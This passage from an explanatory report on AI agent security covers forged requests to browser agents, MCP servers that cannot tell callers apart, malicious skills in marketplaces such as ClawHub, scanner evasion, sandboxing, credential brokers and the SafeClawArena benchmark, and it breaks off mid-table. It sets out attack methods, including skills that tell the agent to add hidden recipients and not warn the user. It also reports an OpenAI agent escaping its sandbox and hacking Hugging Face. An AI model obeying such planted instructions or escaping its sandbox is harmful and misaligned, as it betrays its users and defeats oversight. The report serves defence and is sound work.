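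Anthropic has since taken the extension out of beta. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* does not mention the forged click, but it says that Claude now approves actions by itself when a classifier, a separate model that screens each action, judges them safe and consistent with the user's original request. Users can return to approving actions by hand. If a forged click still started a task, the classifier would presumably compare Claude's actions with the forged request and find that they matched.

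Anthropic also reports that no prompt injection succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in its latest browser tests with full safeguards, compared with 3.8% without them. Those tests cover hostile text in the web content Claude reads, so they provide little evidence about requests that appear to come from the user, though they are good evidence about the danger they test.

### Chrome's Gemini panel

In Chrome's case, the outside program did not need to persuade a model. Google built a side panel into Chrome for Gemini, its AI assistant, and gave the panel powers that no ordinary website has, including reading local files and taking screenshots. The panel loaded its contents from a web address that users can also open in a normal tab.

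Chrome trusted the Gemini panel, which ran whatever code its web page contained. Chrome also lets extensions alter traffic between the browser and websites, as ad blockers do. An extension that alters the Gemini site in an ordinary tab gains no special powers, but Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that Chrome allowed the same alteration when the site loaded inside the panel. An extension with basic permissions could therefore add its own code to the panel, and Chrome would treat that code as part of Gemini.

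Unit 42 showed that a user only had to open a panel they had reason to trust for such an extension to attack. The extension could then turn on the camera and microphone without asking, read local files and folders, take screenshots of any HTTPS site, and display a false login page inside the panel.

Unit 42 reported the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, on 23 October 2025. Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* lists the fixed version as Chrome 143.0.7499.192 and the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10.

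### The same weakness in other products

Weizman's employer, the security company Forever Security, published research in September 2026 on five products in which a browser extension could take over the AI agent. The Gemini flaw was one of them. Clubic lists the results and the rewards that the vendors paid:

| Product | What an attacker could reach | Public record of the flaw | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
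| Gemini in Chrome | Files, camera, microphone, screenshots | CVE-2026-0628, fixed in January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Copilot in Edge | The agent and control of the browser | CVE-2026-55945, fixed in early July 2026 | $5,000 |
| Comet (Perplexity) | All files and full control of the agent | No CVE number | $7,000 |
| Opera Neon | Emails and data the agent displayed | No CVE number | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Emails and data the agent displayed | No CVE number | $600 |

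Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA* describes a flaw in Comet, whose agent accepted commands from several of Perplexity's web addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main one. The researchers' extension placed its code on the test site and made the agent summarise the five latest emails in a test account and send the summary elsewhere. An agent that trusts several addresses is only as safe as the weakest of them. Koi, another security company, had found a similar problem in Claude's extension, which trusted every address ending in claude.ai. A flaw in a component at one of those addresses let any website send Claude instructions, so an attacker didn't need a malicious extension.

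All five attacks required the user to have installed a malicious extension, and Weizman knew of no real-world attacks. But the extension needed only the kind of permissions that ad blockers ordinarily have, so a user who read its permissions would have seen nothing unusual.

In November Weizman showed that the orders could reach beyond the browser. Dispatch is a feature that lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an agent that can run commands on their computer. It also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, so a script on that site sent Claude Desktop a request to install a software package. Claude did not proceed at first because the package was unfamiliar, and the script replied with a reassurance written as if by the user. The requests for approval appeared on the same web page, so the script could accept them. The package opened the Calculator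 app, a harmless proof that an attacker could run code on the machine.

The orders could go to a different computer, such as a work laptop signed in to the same personal account as a home browser. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that the researchers described this case but did not demonstrate it. They also said that Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions allow the same attack, but they did not publish a test.

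Anthropic received the report on 14 May and accepted it as valid on 19 May, but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. The researchers say Anthropic told them in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, The Hacker News found that Dispatch's help page listed the feature as closed to new users but said some existing subscribers could "keep using it for now." The researchers said then that the flaw could still be exploited.

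### MCP servers that do not tell callers apart

The same mistake can occur at an MCP server, which acts on the agent's requests using the access it holds, such as a login to the firm's accounts. If another program can contact the server, the server needs a way to distinguish that program's requests from those of the agent the user approved.

Huang and colleagues call the failure to do so caller identity confusion, and they trace it to the model's position between users and tools. In an ordinary web application, the user-facing software passes along the user's identity with each request. A language model is often an outside service that keeps no record of the user's identity and can't be relied on to forward it. Many developers therefore have the user log in once and let the server reuse that login. The protocol allows this without specifying whose requests the login should cover.

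Their analysis tool first found the point in each server's code where a tool request triggers execution. It then traced the code from there to sensitive operations, such as running a command or opening a file, and looked for an authorization check on the current request along that path. Where the code was ambiguous, the tool ran the server and tried the operation. On a sample of 100 projects, it detected authorization with a recall of 92.3% for Python and 90.1% for JavaScript and TypeScript, with false positive rates below 5%.

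The overall rate of 46.4% counts every server collected, but the detailed results cover only 5,400 of them:

| Result | Servers | Share of the 5,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks authorization on each request | 2,554 | 47.3% |
| No check | 1,279 | 23.7% |
| Checks once, then reuses the stored result | 242 | 4.5% |
| Checks while running, but incompletely or from shared state | 1,639 | 30.4% |

The last three rows add up to more than the 2,846 insecure servers because some fail in more than one way. The insecure servers make up 52.7% of the 5,400. Developer tools are therefore about average at 52%, although Huang and colleagues single them out as particularly worrying because of that rate. Popular servers were not more secure. Of the 66 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 43 (65.2%) were insecure, compared with 51.9% of those with 50 or fewer, although 66 is a small group.

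The access an outsider could gain depends on the server. One server passed a caller's input to a program on the host, and an attacker could use this to run other commands. Others let any caller move the mouse and type, or use a company's Slack account through a login made at startup. The attacker must be able to reach the server, and if the server uses authorization, the user must already have granted it. In a separate check of 87 popular MCP projects, the researchers found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands remotely. Other people had already reported two of the eight, and at least one of the others now has a fix.

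### Malware that used the developer's own agents

Criminals used this route in August 2025 by publishing altered versions of Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. Malware in the package used any coding agents it found on the developer's machine to search for passwords, keys and other secrets.

The malware ran under the developer's account, so it could have opened the same files itself. Using the agents saved the attackers some of the work of coding in every place a secret might be, since a model can recognise a key in an unfamiliar file. The agents could not reliably detect that a program, not the developer, had started them. The Nx attackers gained less authority from the agents than the browser extensions did, because their malware already had most of the agents' permissions.

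### Checking the caller and the user's action

An agent that receives an order needs to establish which program sent it and whether the user meant it. Claude in Chrome treated a message's web address as proof of both, and Dispatch treated a signed-in session the same way. Weizman argues that a signed-in session is not evidence that the user authorized a command on their machine.

LayerX recommends that Claude in Chrome accept messages only from named extensions instead of from a whole website, and that the parties sign their requests. Signing would stop an attacker who can only impersonate the website from outside. It would do less against a script running inside the page, because the script may be able to use the page's signing key or have the page sign for it. A page that can command an agent therefore also has to be protected from changes by other extensions. Unit 42 found that the Gemini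 panel lacked this protection.

Tying a request to a user's action depends partly on where the user acts. Claude's side panel was a sound place to ask for approval because other extensions could not press its buttons, and the remaining attacks bypassed the panel. Dispatch put its approval buttons in a page the attacker controlled, so an approval was not evidence that the user had agreed. Checking that a click came from a person, as Manifold proposed, blocks clicks generated by software, but a person can still be shown a misleading button.

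LayerX also recommends that each approval apply to one specific action and work only once. Before the agent emailed the accounts, its own window would show the bookkeeper the file and the recipient, and the bookkeeper's approval would cover only that email. The agent would have to take those details from the action it was about to perform, since a web page could describe the action falsely.

Such prompts would annoy people who want an agent to work unattended, which is why "Act without asking" exists. A harness could interrupt them less often by asking only when an order comes from a web page or another program, and not when the user types it in the agent's own window. This protects against a browser extension or a remote caller, but much less against malware like that in Nx, which runs under the user's account and may be able to imitate the user's typing or read the keys that prove a caller's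 identity.

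## Malicious extensions in public marketplaces

Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far, but criminals also publish malicious extensions, mainly skills, in public marketplaces. Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in 600 to nearly one in five. The estimates cover different collections, and some include everything a scanner flagged while others include only confirmed attacks.

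### Skills that misbehaved when run

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful count of malicious extensions. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP, two community sites that list skills hosted on GitHub. They searched each skill's instructions and scripts for 14 patterns known from earlier attacks, such as collecting access keys or sending data to an outside address. They checked the code with fixed rules and the instructions with both rules and a language model, because harmful wording varies too much for rules alone. The search flagged 4,287 skills (4.4%).

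A match was weak evidence, since many legitimate skills read a key or send data. The researchers therefore ran all 4,287 matching skills in isolated containers with fake keys as bait, and recorded the files, programs and network connections each skill used. They saw suspicious behavior in 762 cases, such as a skill sending a fake key to an outside server. Two researchers reviewed each case and counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed that it was. That left 157 skills, 3.7% of those flagged and 0.16% of the whole collection. Most of the rejected cases were legitimate tools that handle sensitive material, such as password managers. The two sites have since removed all 157.

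Liu and colleagues treat their count of 157 malicious skills as a lower bound. Each container ran for at most 60 seconds, so they re-examined a sample of 413 of the 4,130 flagged skills they had not confirmed. About eight were attacks that needed several sessions to appear, which suggests about 80 in the full group. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. Such triggers may be harmless, so the study neither establishes nor rules out that thousands more skills were malicious. The researchers also never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and some malicious code may have detected the container and stayed inactive.

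The 157 skills contained 632 malicious elements, about four each. The most common were commands to download and run an outside script (159), wording that steered the agent's behaviour (119), for instance to keep it from warning the user, and the collection of keys and passwords (112). Of the 632 elements, 532 (84.2%) were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% were in program files.

Of the 632 elements, 84.2% were in SKILL.md, but only 209 of the 632 worked by misleading the model. At least 323 of those in SKILL.md were therefore something else, chiefly commands that the agent was to run as part of the skill. A scanner that checked only the bundled scripts would have missed most of the 632 elements.

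An attacker can make a skill malicious by writing very little. One email skill had the agent add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient and not mention it to the user. Another was a copy of a legitimate 484-line presentation skill with three lines added, which had the agent run a "backup" script that uploaded the user's files to the attacker.

A single actor produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills (54.1%). Each posed as a tool for a different known brand, across 15 industries including financial services. All 85 contained the same 26 lines of text, in which the actor assured users that their passwords would never leave the machine, while the skill installed code from outside. A bookkeeper looking for a skill that works with a well-known accounting service would have been a natural target. The actor's skills held 370 of the 632 malicious elements, so the 84.2% figure partly describes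 one author's template. Without this actor, the share of malicious skills would fall from 0.16% to 0.07%.

### ClawHavoc

The largest early campaign took place on ClawHub, OpenClaw's own marketplace, where anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026. On 31 January seven accounts uploaded 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. Koi disclosed the campaign the next day, named it ClawHavoc, and counted 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 it had audited.

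The skills were disguised as tools for trading cryptocurrency, summarising videos or connecting to office software. Many had 500 to 700 lines of convincing documentation that presented a download as a necessary setup step. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, reported hundreds of such skills on 2 February in *From Automation to Infection* (2026). On Macs the download was usually Atomic Stealer, which collects browser passwords, login cookies, saved system passwords, keys for other machines and cryptocurrency wallets.

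In some cases the agent carried out the set-up step, and in others the user did it by hand. When the user did it, the attack barely needed the agent's permissions, because the user started the malware. Antiy thinks technically skilled people were easy to deceive this way because they are used to installing helper programs before a new tool will work. Other skills directly used the permissions they inherited from the agent. One that offered weather forecasts also read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys for paid AI services and sent the contents to the attacker.

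### Why the counts disagree

In Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from major marketplaces. The antivirus company ESET scanned nearly 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and classed over 3,000 as malicious, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). The third part of VirusTotal's series on the subject, published in October 2026, covered 35,878 skills that had reached the service. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) repeats its totals.

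| Source | Collection | What it counted | Malicious | Examined | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | Skills that misbehaved when run | 157 | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| ESET | Skills scanned by May 2026 | Skills it classed as malicious | Over 3,000 | Nearly 900,000 | About 0.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | Major marketplaces, early 2026 | Confirmed malicious payloads | 76 | 3,984 | 1.9% |
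| Koi | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | Malicious skills it found in an audit | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% |
| VirusTotal | Skills submitted to it | Skills it classed as malicious | 6,637 | 35,878 | 18.5% |
| Antiy | ClawHub uploads to 5 February 2026 | Malicious packages, including removed ones | 1,184 | No matching total | None |

Koi and Antiy examined the same marketplace within days of each other. Antiy's count of 1,184 packages is larger because it covers the upload history, including packages that ClawHub had already taken down. There is no suitable total for turning this count into a percentage, because most of those packages were no longer among the 3,498 skills that ClawHub held after the clean-up. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages.

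The shares for ClawHub describe one marketplace during an attack. The share would probably be much lower there at another time, or on sites that list skills from all over GitHub. VirusTotal's 18.5% is high because people and marketplaces often send it files to check when something looks wrong, so its collection doesn't represent what a user would find when browsing.

Between March and May, the number of malicious skills ESET found grew from about 600 to over 3,000. The number it had scanned grew faster, from 60,000 to almost 900,000, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to about 0.3%. The increase in scanning explains at least some of the growth in the count.

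Scanner warnings are also much more common than confirmed attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of their skills, about 534, and confirmed 76 malicious payloads. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), a technical report on such scanning, uses language models and fixed rules to assign the critical label. The label covers password theft, but also programs that need elevated privileges, as some legitimate software does. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues published scanner verdicts on 67,453 skills and deliberately did not use them to estimate how many were malicious.

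The studies agree more on how the attacks work. VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of its 6,637 malicious skills. The harmful part of these was ordinary language in the documentation. It also found that only 90 of the 6,637 (1.4%) hid the harmful part from a person reading the file. In most of the others it was visible but often written to look routine. Ox Security studied 542,207 software components, including skills and MCP servers, between July and October 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 44% of the skills Ox flagged contained instructions for the agent to send data out, and none ran code at installation.

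### Extensions that became malicious later

In September 2025 Koi reported that an update to postmark-mcp had begun copying users' email to the package's author. The package was an MCP server that let agents send messages through Postmark, an email delivery service, and its developer had no connection to that company. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, but the update added the author's address to each message as a hidden recipient.

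The server used only the permission to send mail, which it needed for its job. Asking the user to approve every message would not have exposed the copying, because the server would have added the extra recipient after the approval.

Attackers used the same delay on a larger scale on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes the July 2026 campaign, which the security company Zenity discovered. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and left the copies harmless until they had gathered installs. They then added instructions for the agent to collect and send out login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, along with details of the machine. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that the attackers seemed to be reserving for later.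 Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users had to delete installed copies themselves.

Most malicious extensions may be harmful from their first version. Ox found that 82% of malicious MCP servers were harmful in the first version it observed. The figure doesn't cover skills, and a server could have changed before Ox first looked at it. Checking only updates would miss most attacks.

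### Installs, infections and losses

One family of skills in the skills.sh campaign had more than 1.7 million installs, but TechRadar notes that this is an aggregate count of installs, not people. The total covers every skill in the family, and a person who installs a skill on three machines can count three times. It also includes installs made while the copies were still harmless. To lose anything, a user had to receive the malicious version and then have an agent act on it. Zenity could not say how many people this happened to.

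Other large figures also measure only reach. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available on ClawHub on 5 February, with 14,285 downloads between them, but people can download a package without following its false set-up steps. Constantin reports that AIR's harmless test skill reached 26,000 agents.

In the TrojanPony campaign, which AIR described in November 2026, attackers copied known skills and plugins for Claude Code, left the original features working, and added a password stealer for Windows. AIR counted 487 public repositories containing the malware. According to ID.nl's *Honderden nepmodules voor Claude Code installeren wachtwoordsteler op Windows*, these included hundreds of copies of skills, 20 repositories belonging to an honest developer whose access token the attackers had stolen, and a fake version of a video game. The count doesn't measure the number of victims, because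 a repository may have had no users or thousands.

The published accounts of ClawHavoc, the skills.sh campaign and TrojanPony give no total for infected computers or stolen money. The lack of totals is only weak evidence that losses were small, because a thief can use a stolen password months later and the victim may never connect the loss with the skill. It is clearer who was affected in the postmark-mcp case, because anyone who sent a message through the altered version also sent it to that version's author.

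### What marketplace screening catches

ClawHub had almost no review before ClawHavoc. Afterwards, it first added a button for reporting skills and automatically hid any that three or more users had reported. It then began to scan every published skill with VirusTotal, which uses a language model to judge what the skill does. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans all skills daily. OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, called the scanning "one layer" of defence, and it cannot reliably recognise harmful instructions in ordinary language.

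Unit 42 examined ClawHub from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that this screening had not blocked. Two delivered password stealers to Macs through a fake setup step, the same kind that over 300 ClawHavoc skills had used months earlier. In mid-May, one of these two had a "Pass" verdict and the other had no verdict. A third skill was still available in May, although another researcher had publicly described it in March. OpenClaw deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

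The other two skills stole no passwords. One gave financial advice and had the agent recommend products through links that paid the skill's author a commission. The author could change the list of about 60 products at any time without changing the skill. The second had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet, so that the operator could buy a new token cheaply before its public launch.

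Unit 42 did not report how many malicious skills the screening had stopped, so its five cases do not give a failure rate, but they do show that the screening missed some attacks that closely resembled known ones. In late November, skills.sh still listed a TrojanPony skill that had passed three automated checks. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reports a count by the security company Acronis, also without a total for comparison.

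*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often scanners miss malicious skills, though it did not test ClawHub's own system. The researchers took 1,613 malicious skills from a ClawHub archive and tested eight scanners that check a skill's files without running it. They then altered each skill's appearance without changing what it did. With the more thorough of two alteration methods, over 90% of the skills got past every scanner. The best scanner detected 99% of a set of real malicious skills before they were altered, but only 10% after the lighter alterations. The altered skills still worked in Codex and Claude Code.

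These results apply to an attacker who has read the scanners' rules, which was possible because the scanners are open source. The skills in VirusTotal's collection suggest that many criminals make no such effort. A scanner can therefore be useful against careless attackers but still fail against a determined one.

The team's alternative, SkillDetonate, has an agent use each skill inside a sandbox and watches what happens. It labels sensitive data when the agent reads it and follows the label through files, programs, network connections and the text the model handles. However an attacker rewrites a skill's files, a skill that steals a key still has to read the key and send it somewhere. SkillDetonate detected 97% of attacks on a benchmark of 150 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless ones. On real malicious skills it detected 87%, and altering their appearance made little difference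 to that rate.

Even with a 2% false alarm rate, most alerts can be false when few skills are malicious. Suppose a marketplace ran SkillDetonate on the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, and only the 157 they identified were malicious. At 87% detection, it would catch about 137 of them and also flag about 1,960 harmless skills, so only one alert in 15 would be correct. With Koi's figures for ClawHub, it would catch about 297 malicious skills and flag about 50 harmless ones, so six alerts in seven would be correct. The tool would therefore be far more useful to reviewers during a campaign, when a larger share of skills is malicious.

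Each test takes about two and a half minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. Testing the whole collection on one machine would take about 170 days, but a marketplace could run many tests at once. It would also need to test each version of a skill only once, as long as the skill did not depend on outside pages that could change.

SkillDetonate also can detect only what the agent does during the test. It misses an attack if the conditions for it never arise or if the agent skips the harmful instruction, which Help Net Security reports as the main reason the tool missed real malicious skills. A skill like the financial adviser is also hard to catch because, in a sandbox, it would fetch a list of products and recommend some of them, as an honest adviser might. A reviewer would have to notice who earned the commission.

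## Running extension code in its own sandbox

Marketplace scanners miss some malicious extensions, so the harm also depends on what an extension can access once installed. A sandbox limits that access even when nobody has recognised the extension as malicious. It can enclose the whole agent and all its extensions, or a single extension, which then has less access than the agent that uses it.

### A sandbox around the agent or around the extension

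Suppose the bookkeeper runs the agent in a sandbox that contains the firm's accounts folder and nothing else from the computer. A malicious invoice script could no longer read private letters in the home folder or install a program that starts with the computer. But the agent still needs its logins for the mailbox and the calendar, and the script runs in the same sandbox with the same access, so it could still send the firm's mail to a stranger.

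The bookkeeper could instead leave the agent as it is and put only the script in a sandbox, where it can read the invoice folder, write to the spreadsheet and do nothing else.

| What a malicious invoice script can reach | No sandbox | Sandbox around the agent | Sandbox around the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice folder | Read, change | Read, change | Read |
| Invoice spreadsheet | Read, change | Read, change | Change |
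| Other files in the home folder | Read, change | Only those shared with the agent | None |
| Mailbox, calendar and logged-in websites | Same as the agent | Same as the agent | None |
| Keys the agent uses | Read | Read, if they are in the sandbox | None |

The sandbox around the agent may not reduce the number of leak paths counted earlier. The script can still read four stores, although one is now limited to the accounts folder instead of the home folder, and it can still send data out through three channels, so 12 paths remain. If the sandbox also blocked every connection except mail, four would remain. The sandbox around the script reduces the number to zero.

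But a sandbox around the script doesn't protect against the agent's own mistakes. If a misleading email causes the agent to delete a folder, only a sandbox around the agent can protect the files outside that sandbox. A user who worries about both compromised extensions and the agent's mistakes needs both sandboxes.

An extension must also run as a separate program to have its own sandbox. The harness can start a local MCP server, a hook or a skill's script in its own sandbox. A plugin that runs inside the harness's process can't be sandboxed separately unless its author rewrites it to run outside that process.

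### Isolation methods

The same sandboxing methods can confine an agent or a single extension. They differ mainly in how much the confined code still shares with the rest of the machine.

The simplest sandbox is a separate user account, which Android gives to every app. The bookkeeper's computer could run the invoice script under an account that may read the invoice folder and write to the spreadsheet, and the kernel would block the script from opening the bookkeeper's private files. But an ordinary account can still use the network and read any file that is open to all users of the computer.

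Kernel restrictions can confine a program more tightly within one account. Landlock on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS limit which files a program may open, and seccomp, also on Linux, limits which requests it may make to the kernel. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes a tool of this type that also sends the program's network traffic through a proxy, which forwards it only to listed sites. The tool slows programs down very little. But by default its proxy relies on the site name the program supplies and does not decrypt the traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach unlisted sites.

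A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. Anthropic rates its strength as dependent on the setup. For example, a container with a read-only disk and no network confines code more tightly than one with the user's whole home folder attached. Code confined by a container or kernel restrictions still uses the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let it escape. A layer called gVisor reduces this risk by handling most of a container's kernel requests itself. Anthropic estimates that gVisor barely slows pure calculation but can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower.

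WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that run inside another program. A WebAssembly module can calculate, but it cannot open a file or a network connection unless the host program supplies a function for doing so. For the invoice copier, the host might supply one function that returns an invoice and one that adds a row to the spreadsheet. This comes close to Hardy's capabilities, because the module can use only the access it was given. But extension authors have to write for WebAssembly, and an ordinary skill script that starts other programs on the machine would not run unchanged.

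A virtual machine has its own kernel, so hostile code that takes over that kernel must still break through the software that runs the virtual machine. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the simulated hardware. According to Anthropic, a microVM called Firecracker can start in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MiB of memory. Anthropic also warns that virtual machines are not automatically safer than gVisor, because the software that runs them can have flaws too.

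No sandboxing method is escape-proof. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) cites an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which one of its agents exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to escape a sandbox and reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most of the malicious skills that researchers have found in marketplaces were much simpler and used access they already had. Against those skills, what the user shares with the sandbox matters more than the sandboxing method. For example, a virtual machine with the user's whole home folder attached protects that folder no better than no sandbox.

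### Credential brokers

Many extensions need to use an online service, and an extension that holds the service's access key can steal it. A credential broker keeps the key outside the sandbox and uses it on the extension's behalf.

Suppose the invoice spreadsheet is online. To add a row, the script sends a request with either no key or a placeholder where the key should be. The broker checks that the request is going to an approved address, adds the real key and forwards the request. The script receives the reply but never the key. An attacker who stole the placeholder could not use it from another computer, as they could with a real key.

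A broker hides the key from the extension but doesn't limit what the extension can do with it. If the key opens all the firm's spreadsheets and the broker forwards every request to the spreadsheet service, the extension can still read the payroll, which makes the broker a confused deputy. To prevent this, the broker has to identify which extension is behind each request and allow only the operations that extension is permitted to perform.

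A proxy cannot add a key to a request that the script has already encrypted. Anthropic describes two solutions. The proxy can decrypt the traffic, add the key and encrypt it again, which works for any web service but requires the sandbox to trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can call a tool whose server runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request itself. Such a tool can also be limited to part of what the service allows, such as adding a row to one spreadsheet.

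### NemoClaw, IronClaw and SideKernel

NemoClaw is NVIDIA's package for running OpenClaw and several other agents inside one sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview*, the sandbox makes system folders read-only, blocks dangerous kernel requests and stops connections to unapproved addresses until the user allows them. A broker outside the sandbox holds the keys for AI models and MCP servers and substitutes them for placeholders in approved requests. One exception is the login for a WhatsApp account linked by scanning a code, which stays inside the sandbox, where a malicious extension might find it.

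NemoClaw's unusually detailed network rules can specify which program may contact an address and, for many services, which operations it may request. Under the standard GitHub settings, only the Git program can reach the main site, and if someone replaces that program while the sandbox is running, NemoClaw blocks the replacement. But the rules apply to programs rather than extensions, so two skills whose scripts both run in Python would get the same network access, and a plugin inside OpenClaw's process would get OpenClaw's access.

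Some settings also remove much of the protection. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Posture and Control Trade-Offs* warns that every approved address could be used to leak data. The ready-made settings for Outlook give the agent access to email, which the bookkeeper would need. The "Personal" settings let any program in the sandbox connect to almost any address through the two ports that websites use.

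NEAR AI's *ironclaw 0.22.0* describes an agent, IronClaw, that runs each tool in its own WebAssembly sandbox. Every call starts a fresh copy of the tool, with limits on its computing time and memory. A tool has no access by default. Its author or the user must grant it each ability, such as reading from the agent's workspace or contacting a listed address. IronClaw adds keys to the tool's requests outside the sandbox and scans the responses for secrets before the tool receives them.

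If the invoice copier were an IronClaw tool, it could read invoices and contact the spreadsheet service without access to the mailbox. But the bookkeeper's copier is a skill. NEAR AI's *Crate ironclaw* lists a separate system for skills in the SKILL.md format, whose written instructions go to the model and cannot run in WebAssembly.

SideKernel, which Prasakis built at the Georgia Institute of Technology, runs Claude Code in a microVM on a Mac. Claude Code can access the user's current folder but needs the user's approval to access any other file. A broker on the Mac adds the user's Claude credentials to requests, so the sandbox holds no copy of them after the first login. SideKernel can cut off all network access except to Anthropic's model service, but it cannot yet allow other chosen sites while blocking the rest.

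SideKernel automatically copies the user's skills, plugins and helper agents into the microVM so that Claude Code works there as it does outside. This includes any malicious plugin. Such a plugin cannot reach the rest of the Mac, but it can change or delete anything in the shared folder and use whatever the agent can use inside the microVM, because the design does not protect the agent from its extensions. Nobody has yet done a formal security review of SideKernel.

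### How many developers use a sandbox

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis surveyed 80 people online, 68 of whom used AI coding agents. Twenty-six of those 68 (38.2%) currently ran their agents in an isolated environment, seven had stopped doing so, and 35 never had.

The survey was informal, and its respondents came from Prasakis's professional contacts, a startup community and Georgia Tech's online forums. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis thinks the rate among developers in general is probably much lower. But the survey may also have undercounted sandbox use, because seven of the 35 people who said they had never used a sandbox also said that the one built into their agent was sufficient. If all seven had it turned on, the survey's figure would be 33 of 68, or 48.5%.

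Of the 35 who went without a sandbox, 21 had never considered one and 11 knew of no good option, while only four had looked into it and found it too difficult. Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were having to set everything up again and getting network connections to work, with eight mentions each. Sharing files with the sandbox had seven. All three problems follow from isolation itself, since a sandbox that starts empty protects more but needs more setup.

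Prasakis then compared SideKernel with four competitors on 23 tasks related to these complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each managed 19, and the other three managed 12. Prasakis designed both the tests and one of the products, and the tests measured convenience rather than security.

### SafeClawArena

The most direct test of hardened agents is SafeClawArena, a benchmark of 406 attacks. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran it on OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw (a variant of OpenClaw with added defences), with five models on each platform, for 6,090 runs in total.

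Every attack ran in a fresh container with the real harness and fake credentials that contained unique markers. A program then searched for those markers in nine places, including the agent's replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. For some attacks it checked other things, such as whether a planted instruction survived a restart and changed the agent's behaviour in the next session, or whether the agent followed a hostile document instead of the user. The table shows the average attack success rate across the five models.

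| Type of attack | Tasks | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills and plugins | 100 | 68.0% | 64.2% | 24.8% |
| Tampering with memory or settings | 60 | 55.7% | 53.3% | 45.3% |
| Credentials leaking through the agent's work | 146 | 42.6% | 42.6% | 30.5% |
| Hostile text in documents | 100 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 45.0% |
| All attacks | 406 | 53.5% | 51.7% | 34.9% |

In 20 of the tasks, a skill contained a native plugin that copied credentials into a file when the harness started. These attacks succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, with every model, because the code ran before the model received any text. They never succeeded on SeClaw, which does not load plugins that come with skills, so its users can't use legitimate ones either.

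NemoClaw's overall rate was 1.8 points below OpenClaw's. Niu and colleagues say the difference is small because NemoClaw runs the harness and the agent's tools under separate user accounts, which does not restrict individual operations or skills. This is good evidence against relying on separate accounts alone. It is weaker evidence about NemoClaw's other limits, because the credentials were inside the sandbox from the start and a program on the same machine simulated Google's services. Many of the attacks could therefore succeed without crossing a boundary that NemoClaw guards. The benchmark did not measure how well the sandbox protected the rest of the computer.

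SeClaw's advantage was largest on malicious skills and plugins, at 43.2 points. The published results allow a breakdown of that gap:

| Part of the attack group | Tasks | Fall in success rate, OpenClaw to SeClaw | Contribution to the 43.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins bundled with skills | 20 | 100 points | 20.0 |
| Scripts bundled with skills | 20 | 32 points | 6.4 |
| Written instructions in skills | 60 | 28 points | 16.8 |

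Nearly half of the advantage therefore came from removing a feature. Removing settings also helped, since six of the ten attacks on the harness's configuration targeted options that SeClaw does not have. Niu and colleagues did not switch off SeClaw's defences one at a time, so the rest of the improvement could have come from its optional container, its checks on skills or other differences in how it runs. None of the three platforms fully confines each skill to its own sandbox, and the benchmark did not include IronClaw, so it does not show how much a sandbox around each extension would help.

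The benefit of SeClaw's defences also depended heavily on the model:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
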